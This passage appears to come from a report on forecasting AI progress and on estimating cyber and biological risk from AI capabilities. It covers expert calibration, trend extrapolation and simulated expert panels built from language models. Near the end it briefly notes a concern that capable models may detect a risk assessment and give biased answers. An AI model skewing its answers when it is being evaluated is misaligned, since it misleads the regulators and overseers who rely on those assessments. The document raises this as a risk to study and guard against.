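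Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster one didn't last. He also hadn't appreciated that a steady trend in log-odds makes scores rise sharply once they are no longer near the bottom of the scale. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts have been more accurate since, but few of the newer ones can have resolved yet.

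### Many outcomes, one trend

Half of all outcomes should fall outside a calibrated expert's 25th to 75th percentile range, a quarter on each side. Suppose five outcomes in a row are above an expert's 75th percentile. If the questions are independent, a calibrated expert has a 0.25⁵ chance of this, or about 0.001, and few people would keep trusting her intervals. If one trend drives all five outcomes, the chance is 0.25, which shouldn't be very surprising.

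The same few models set most of the records on AI benchmarks, so forecast errors are correlated, but only partly, because companies put more effort into some tasks than others. If the errors follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of five such misses is about 4%. That is a reason to doubt the expert's intervals, but much weaker evidence than a 0.1% chance would be.

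How strongly the XPT results favour the experts over the superforecasters also depends on whether the four AI outcomes were independent. The experts gave each outcome a higher probability. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities favours the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflected a single surprise, the evidence is only as strong as one question, which favours them by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

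A rough formula shows how much information correlated questions contain. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions tell us as much about the panel's average error as this number of independent ones:

> effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions count as about three independent ones (20 ÷ 6.7). Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3). A panel learns more from questions with different causes, such as benchmark scores, company revenue, office use and public opinion, and from spreading them over several years.

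As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published coverage, the share of forecast intervals that contained the outcome, for a panel of AI experts. Earlier that year, Sarma and colleagues listed the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. The closest available evidence is Prieto's percentiles, which describe a crowd on a website. The AI Digest comparison includes only medians, and the XPT summary gives each group's probabilities but not how many individuals' intervals contained the outcome.

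FRI could start to fill this gap with LEAP's quartiles. It should publish the shares of outcomes that fall below, inside and above the experts' intervals, because coverage alone can hide a bias. If 10 of 20 outcomes fall inside an expert's 50% intervals and the other 10 all fall above them, her coverage is perfect, but she consistently expects too little progress.

### Practical corrections

The first correction is to extend the upper end of the interval, towards faster progress. Past errors give a rough idea of how far. Six cases in this section give a starting score, a median forecast and a later score as percentages. In these cases, the actual change in log-odds was 0.5, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.9 times the forecast change.

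The expert in the earlier examples gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 20, 45 and 80 for a benchmark with a best score of 17. Her 95th percentile allows for a step 2.1 times as large as her median step. Two of the six past steps were larger than that, so 80 looks too low. Raising it to 90 would allow for a step 2.7 times as large, which covers five of the six. Her 5th percentile already allows for almost no progress, so it doesn't need to change. Six cases are too few to set a percentile precisely, and these ratios are probably too high because people are more likely to write about surprising results.

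Experts may need this correction even when they know about recent progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses forecasts for the year that its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time already seemed clearly too conservative.

An organiser can also show trend forecasts, preferably more than one, next to the panel's, since extending the trend was more accurate than most individual forecasters in the XPT. The table gives forecasts extrapolated from the FrontierMath scores of June 2024, April 2025 and August 2025 (about 1%, 19% and 29%).

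| Trend extended from August 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since June 2024, in log-odds | 54% | 93% |
| Since April 2025, in log-odds | 42% | 71% |
| Since April 2025, in percentage points | 39% | 62% |
| Actual score | 41% | 94% |

The shorter trends were almost exactly right for December and far too low for the following September. The longer trend was too high for December and nearly right for September. That was partly luck, because starting it from 2% instead of 1% would lower its September forecast to 87%. Nobody could have known in August 2025 which trend to trust, but an expert who saw that their forecasts ranged from 62% to 93% would have found it hard to defend a narrow interval.

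The table also shows why a log scale helps. The two trends that start in April 2025 differ by 9 points in September 2026 only because one is in log-odds and the other in percentage points. For quantities without a ceiling, such as revenue or task length, the organiser can ask for growth factors. An expert might give a median growth factor of 3 for revenue and a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6, with both limits equally far from the median on a log scale. The organiser then multiplies these factors by the latest baseline, and can update the forecast if somebody revises that baseline, as happened with AI-assisted work.

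### The case against correcting for the last error

All these corrections are based on past errors, and the next error may go the other way. After the 2022 MATH result, an organiser could have noted that the actual step was 3.9 times the forecast step and multiplied every later forecast step by 3.9. If a forecaster's median for 2023 had been 70%, this correction would have raised it to 96%, but the actual score was 69.6%.

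Experts also learn from their own mistakes, as Steinhardt did, so an organiser who corrects their forecasts may adjust for an error they have already adjusted for. LEAP's members have already raised some of their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040, on a scale that goes up to 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and 11% of the participants lowered their ratings by more than a point, so this is weak evidence that the whole panel has corrected itself. But a correction based on their 2025 errors may be too large for their 2026 forecasts.

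The direction of the error also depends on the subject. An organiser who learned from benchmarks to expect faster progress, and adjusted every forecast to match, would have worsened the forecasts of public concern, AI papers and carbon capture. Even for benchmarks, a correction that suits a score of 10% may not suit one of 80%, where a few faulty problems can keep scores from rising. This may be why respondents' forecasts were too high when they expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach the ceiling quickly.

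These objections apply most strongly to moving the median. Extending the upper end of an interval adds only a small penalty if progress turns out to be ordinary. Under the interval score, raising the 95th percentile from 80 to 90 adds 10 points to the penalty when the outcome is below 80, but reduces it by 190 points when the outcome is 90 or more. The extension therefore lowers the average penalty if the chance of an outcome of at least 90 is above about 5%.

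It is better to let the experts correct their own forecasts. After they give their first intervals, the organiser can show them the panel's past errors and the trend forecasts, then ask whether they want to change anything. An expert who keeps her 95th percentile at 80 may have a good reason, such as knowing that a fifth of the problems have wrong answer keys. If the organiser also wants to apply a correction, they should set it before the outcomes are known and publish the corrected forecast next to the experts' own, so that both can be scored later.

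## Estimating what AI capabilities imply for real-world risk

Even if a panel perfectly forecast next year's best score on a cybersecurity benchmark, a regulator would still not know how much damage attackers would do with a model that good. The damage also depends on how many people attack, how well their targets defend themselves and what a successful attack costs, none of which any benchmark measures.

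Risk modellers therefore ask experts a conditional question, such as:

> Suppose the best available model can solve this benchmark task but nothing harder. What is the probability that a criminal group with full access to the model completes this stage of an attack? Please give your lowest and highest plausible values, your best guess, and your confidence that the true value lies between the first two.

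Experts answer the question assuming that a model has achieved the benchmark result, so their estimates can be equally useful whether they expect such a model next month or in ten years. When a real model reaches that level, the organiser can look up the estimates instead of convening a new panel.

### From a benchmark result to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues published a six-step method for estimating real-world risk from AI capabilities in December 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, compares it with one other leading proposal. The report openly discusses the weaknesses of both methods, although developers of each co-wrote it.

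The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Standard categories give 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a few that are realistic, common in past incidents or likely to change a lot with AI.

They then turn each scenario into a formula:

> yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

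An attack usually has to succeed at several stages, and the modellers estimate a probability for each. This makes the individual questions easier, but errors compound across stages. Five stages with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 33%, while five at 90% give 59%, so an expert who is ten points too high at every stage nearly doubles the estimated risk. Experts may also picture different ways of getting through the same stage, so their combined estimates might not describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can reasonably estimate each part.

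The third step is to estimate every factor without AI, mostly from past incidents, and have a specialist review the results. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of his twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. A test with three changes and one reviewer is weak evidence, but any organiser could run the same check.

Next, the modellers pick a benchmark for each factor that AI might change. Its tasks should resemble what the attacker has to do, and the best models should still be far from a perfect score. A benchmark can quickly stop meeting the second requirement. The best score on Cybench, which the modellers use, rose from 35% to 82% in 2025.

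In the fifth step, the experts see about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate the factor's value if that were the hardest task a model could reliably (more than nine times out of ten) solve. They follow the IDEA procedure, and superforecasters question their reasons during the discussion. The modellers then interpolate between these difficulty levels to get a value for any model. A real model may not fit any level, though, because it may solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

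A risk model can take the experts a month of part-time work. To save effort, the modellers don't ask how AI changes a probability that is already above 85% without AI.

The last step is to simulate the total damage. Each run draws every factor from the distributions of one randomly chosen expert, so the result is a linear pool of the experts' distributions for total damage.

Taking all the factors from the same expert matters. Suppose one expert expects 50 attempts a year with a 3% chance of success, and another expects 200 with a 12% chance. They expect 1.5 and 24 successful attacks a year, which average 12.75. A simulation that took each factor from a random expert would also produce totals of 6, which neither of them believes, and the average would fall to 9.4.

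### Multiplying three uncertain factors

The total is much less certain than any of its factors. In this invented example, an expert gives the following estimates, all of which follow a bell curve on a log scale:

| Factor | 5th | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Damage per success | $0.25 million | $1 million | $4 million |

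The expert's 95th percentile for attempts is twice her median. If the first two factors are independent, the median number of successful attacks is 6, with a 90% interval from 1.6 to 22, so the 95th percentile is 3.7 times the median. Including damage raises that ratio to 6.7.

The last step depends heavily on whether the factors are independent:

| Relationship between the factors | 90% interval for yearly damage | Median | Mean | Chance of more than $50 million |
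|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.9 million to $40 million | $6 million | $12 million | 3% |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | $0.4 million to $82 million | $6 million | $21 million | 9% |
| All three move together perfectly | $0.25 million to $144 million | $6 million | $39 million | 14% |

The correlations are on the log scale. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives $144 million, which is the 95th percentile of the total only if the factors are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the chance of exceeding that figure is about 0.3%. The median is the same in every row, so an organiser who publishes only the median hides the effect of dependence between the factors.

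Positive dependence is likely when one model helps attackers with everything, because a more capable model may raise the chance of success, which may attract more attackers. Dependence can also be negative if most of the new attackers are beginners who usually fail. A correlation of −0.5 between attempts and success, with damage independent of both, would narrow the interval to between $1.1 million and $32 million.

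Murray and colleagues leave out the link between success and the number of attackers, although they expect one. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. Part of the reason is the work involved, since an expert would have to estimate 45 correlations for ten factors, one for each pair.

An organiser can still ask about the one or two pairs of factors that matter most, for example, "If the probability of success turned out to be 18%, what would your median for attempts be?" An expert who thinks the factors are independent will keep a median of 100. An answer of about 141 implies a correlation of 0.5, and 200 implies perfect correlation.

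The same calculation shows where better information would help most. If the factors are independent, damage per success accounts for 53% of the variance on the log scale and attempts for 13%. Learning the exact number of attempts would lower the 95th percentile of the total from $40 million to $35 million, while learning the exact damage per success would lower it to $22 million. Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for deciding what to study next.

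Even a careful simulation may underestimate the total. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about averages, so one exceptionally destructive attack could exceed them. The formula also excludes kinds of attack the modellers didn't think of. Jackson and colleagues say many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. Such an estimate can show that a risk is too high but not that a model is safe.

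### What human panels have estimated

Lorenz and Fritz describe the results of an earlier study, also led by Malcolm Murray, that tested one link in such a chain in March 2025. Two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that attackers would succeed in developing malware with a model's help, given the hardest Cybench task the model could solve. The organisers told them the probability without AI was 25%.

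Both panels gave higher probabilities for models that could solve harder tasks, but one panel's estimates were consistently lower, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. That gap is large when the question is how much risk AI adds. Suppose the risk without AI is 25%, and the panels estimate the risk with AI at 45% and 62%. Their estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of only 1.4, but the second panel's estimate of the risk AI adds is nearly twice the first's, at 37 points compared with 20.

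Some of the uncertainty came from the benchmark. The organisers ranked the tasks by how long the first human team took to solve them, and the experts thought that one task had taken far longer than its technical difficulty justified. Anyone who relied on the ranking would have overestimated a model that could solve that task.

A larger study by Steve Barrett and others, published alongside the December 2025 method, covered ten quantities in a ransomware scenario. Nine experts estimated them at five capability levels, in two rounds. Each expert had 90 boxes for written reasons, and the group left 13% of its boxes empty. The reasons they wrote averaged 234 characters, or roughly 40 words, which is less than half the length of LEAP's rationales. The shorter length is understandable given how many reasons each expert had to write.

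Biological attacks are so rare that the historical record can only rule out high estimates of their probability. Suppose nobody has deliberately caused a major epidemic in the past 30 years. A yearly probability of 10% is then hard to defend, because it implies only a 4% chance of 30 years without such an epidemic. But a yearly probability of 1% implies a 74% chance and 0.1% implies 97%, so the record barely helps us choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Another decade without a deliberate epidemic would hardly count against an expert who says AI has raised the yearly probability from 0.1% to 1%. Such a decade has a 90% chance if she is right and a 99% chance if AI has changed nothing.

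Such estimates can also be conditioned on experimental results instead of benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues cite work by Halstead and Righetti on the risk that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. One of the conditions in that work is a hypothetical experiment in which AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can do certain difficult laboratory work by ten percentage points. Such a result is closer to the real risk than a benchmark score because it measures what people can do with the model. But these experiments are expensive, and their results go out of date when a better model comes out.

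### Replacing the experts with language models

Few people know enough about both AI and a particular kind of attack to answer these questions, so Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of language models, a method they call Scalable Delphi. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as threat analyst or compliance officer. The copies went through the usual Delphi rounds, and another copy wrote the summary.

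The real quantities are unobservable, so the researchers first tested the panels on something they could check. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. The table shows the average errors in percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other results |
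|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels weren't simply recalling published scores. When asked for the Cybench results without any other data, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Opus 4.1 by 13.4.

This is a good result, but the test is easier than estimating risk. Most of the panels' accuracy came from knowing which AI systems they were judging. When the names of the systems and the benchmark were removed, the correlation between estimates and actual scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A panel that knows a system's reputation and the scores of closely related systems can infer most of the answer. On CyberGym, the largest error occurred when the hidden system was better than all the others and the panel had to extrapolate, as a regulator asking about the next model would have to do.

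### How simulated panels differ from human ones

On the questions from the March 2025 study, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried human panel by 5.0 points on average, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. Both gaps are smaller than the 16.6 points between the two human panels, so the simulated panels gave answers that experts might plausibly give. Whether those answers were accurate is unknown, because nobody knows which human panel, if either, was closer to the truth.

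They diverged much more when they had to estimate counts. The table gives the final medians from the ransomware scenario for the most capable hypothetical model:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (attackers × attempts) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

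The Opus 4.1 panel's total is 19 times the GPT-5.1 panel's, even though both panels' reasons included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement. Estimates of the number of attackers can become implausibly large because they have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

Another disagreement came from the question's wording. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000. Four of the five members of each simulated panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, while the human experts used the full amount. The researchers found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. This time every member started within 6% of $550,000.

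The second round had made this mistake worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. The one member that had interpreted the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after receiving the others' much lower figures. Members of human panels can also move toward the group's estimates, but an organiser usually can't read their private reasoning afterwards.

### Thousands of simulated experts who agree

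Assigning different roles to the same model creates less diversity than using different models. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the panel had read the summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round differences and differences between models indicate uncertainty better than the final spread does.

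In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested this on a far larger scale. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 2,368 descriptions of economists and had each simulated economist answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The simulated panel's median was about as accurate as the human panel's, including in six rounds held after the model's training data ended. But another 100 forecasts from the model, made without any description of an economist, were just as accurate (p = 0.31).

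The simulated economists hardly disagreed about the following year's inflation, with a typical standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human experts. Each panel's median forecast was off by about one point on average. An organiser who used disagreement to measure uncertainty would have been far too confident in either panel, especially the simulated one, whose error was about 23 times its standard deviation, compared with four times for the human panel.

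A linear pool can't fix this, because it widens only when the forecasters disagree. A simulated panel therefore needs members whose intervals are wide enough. In the tests by Lorenz and Fritz, the members' plausible ranges contained the actual score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The ranges had no stated probability, so these figures can't be compared with a target, but 39% is poor for a range meant to be plausible.

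*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence on single models. Vivalt gave six models the published plans of economic studies, mostly randomised experiments, and asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles of results that came out after the models' training data ended. For five of the models, these 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. For GPT-5.1, one of the models Lorenz and Fritz used, the figure was only 65.3%. Errors also tended to be larger when the intervals were wider, so the width of an interval partly indicated how hard a result was to predict.

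That is much better coverage than people usually achieve with their first intervals. But the sample's questions, up to 1,459 of them, come from at most 36 papers, and results within a paper are likely to be related. Economic experiments are also more familiar than AI-enabled attacks. The models were given detailed plans and had thousands of similar experiments in their training data, whereas nobody has published the outcomes of thousands of attacks in which AI's contribution is known.

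### Weighting models by test questions

Organisers can also give test questions to models, which can answer more than fifteen without fatigue. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to multiple-choice exams. They used a fifth of the questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the pools.

Each model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers, unlike in the Classical Model. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 80% scores 0.80. One that gives it 99% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth scores only 0.50, because a single confident mistake sharply lowers the geometric mean.

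With three similarly strong models, weighting raised accuracy on the harder exam from 86.0% to 88.0% and made almost no difference on the easier one. With seven models of mixed quality, it raised accuracy on the harder exam from 83.8% to 87.8%. The best single model in that panel scored 88.0%, so the organiser could have got about the same accuracy by using it alone. But the weighted panel was confidently wrong less often. It gave a wrong answer more than 70% probability on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

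Choosing an exam answer is very different from setting an interval, so an organiser can't use these figures to work out how much weighting would improve a risk estimate. Recent benchmark results that can't have been in the models' training data would make better test questions. But if all the models make the same error about attackers, no set of weights will correct it.

### When a simulated panel is worth using

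The strongest argument for simulated panels is their speed and low cost. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study in about 11 minutes per model, for $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. A human panel takes weeks and requires experts who understand both fields, whom the workshop participants considered very scarce. For a risk model with dozens of factors at five capability levels, simulated estimates may be the only ones available.

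Cheap simulated panels also let organisers repeat a study with one thing changed. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an expert study of sea-level rise, and when they added measurements published after the original, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They don't claim that the size of this change is right. But an organiser can rerun a simulated panel from scratch as often as they like, whereas the original experts could not have forgotten their first answers.

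The most serious objection in the workshop report is circularity, since language models would be used to estimate how dangerous language models are. More capable models may detect that they are part of a risk assessment and give biased answers. Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out simulated experts, but they want independent checks and human oversight. Using models from several companies is a partial check, since the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels produced very different estimates. This check is weaker if all the models learned the same error from similar training data.

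Nobody can check forecasts from human panels or chatbots against real catastrophes, but the human panels' judgement has more legitimacy. A minister defending a decision to restrict a model may find it easier to cite nine named specialists than five copies of a chatbot, even if the chatbot's estimates are as good.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree about the total damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. For example, a safeguard that halves the number of attempts halves the total for both the GPT-5.1 and the Opus 4.1 panel. But the panels' totals differ by a factor of 19, which makes them almost useless for judging whether yearly damage will exceed a legal threshold.

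For now, simulated panels make sense for a first pass through the whole risk model, using AI models from at least two companies with no discussion between them. The organiser can then find the few factors that contribute most to the variance and ask human experts about those. The experts should answer before they see the simulated estimates. In the invented example, that would mean asking about damage per success first and the number of attempts last.
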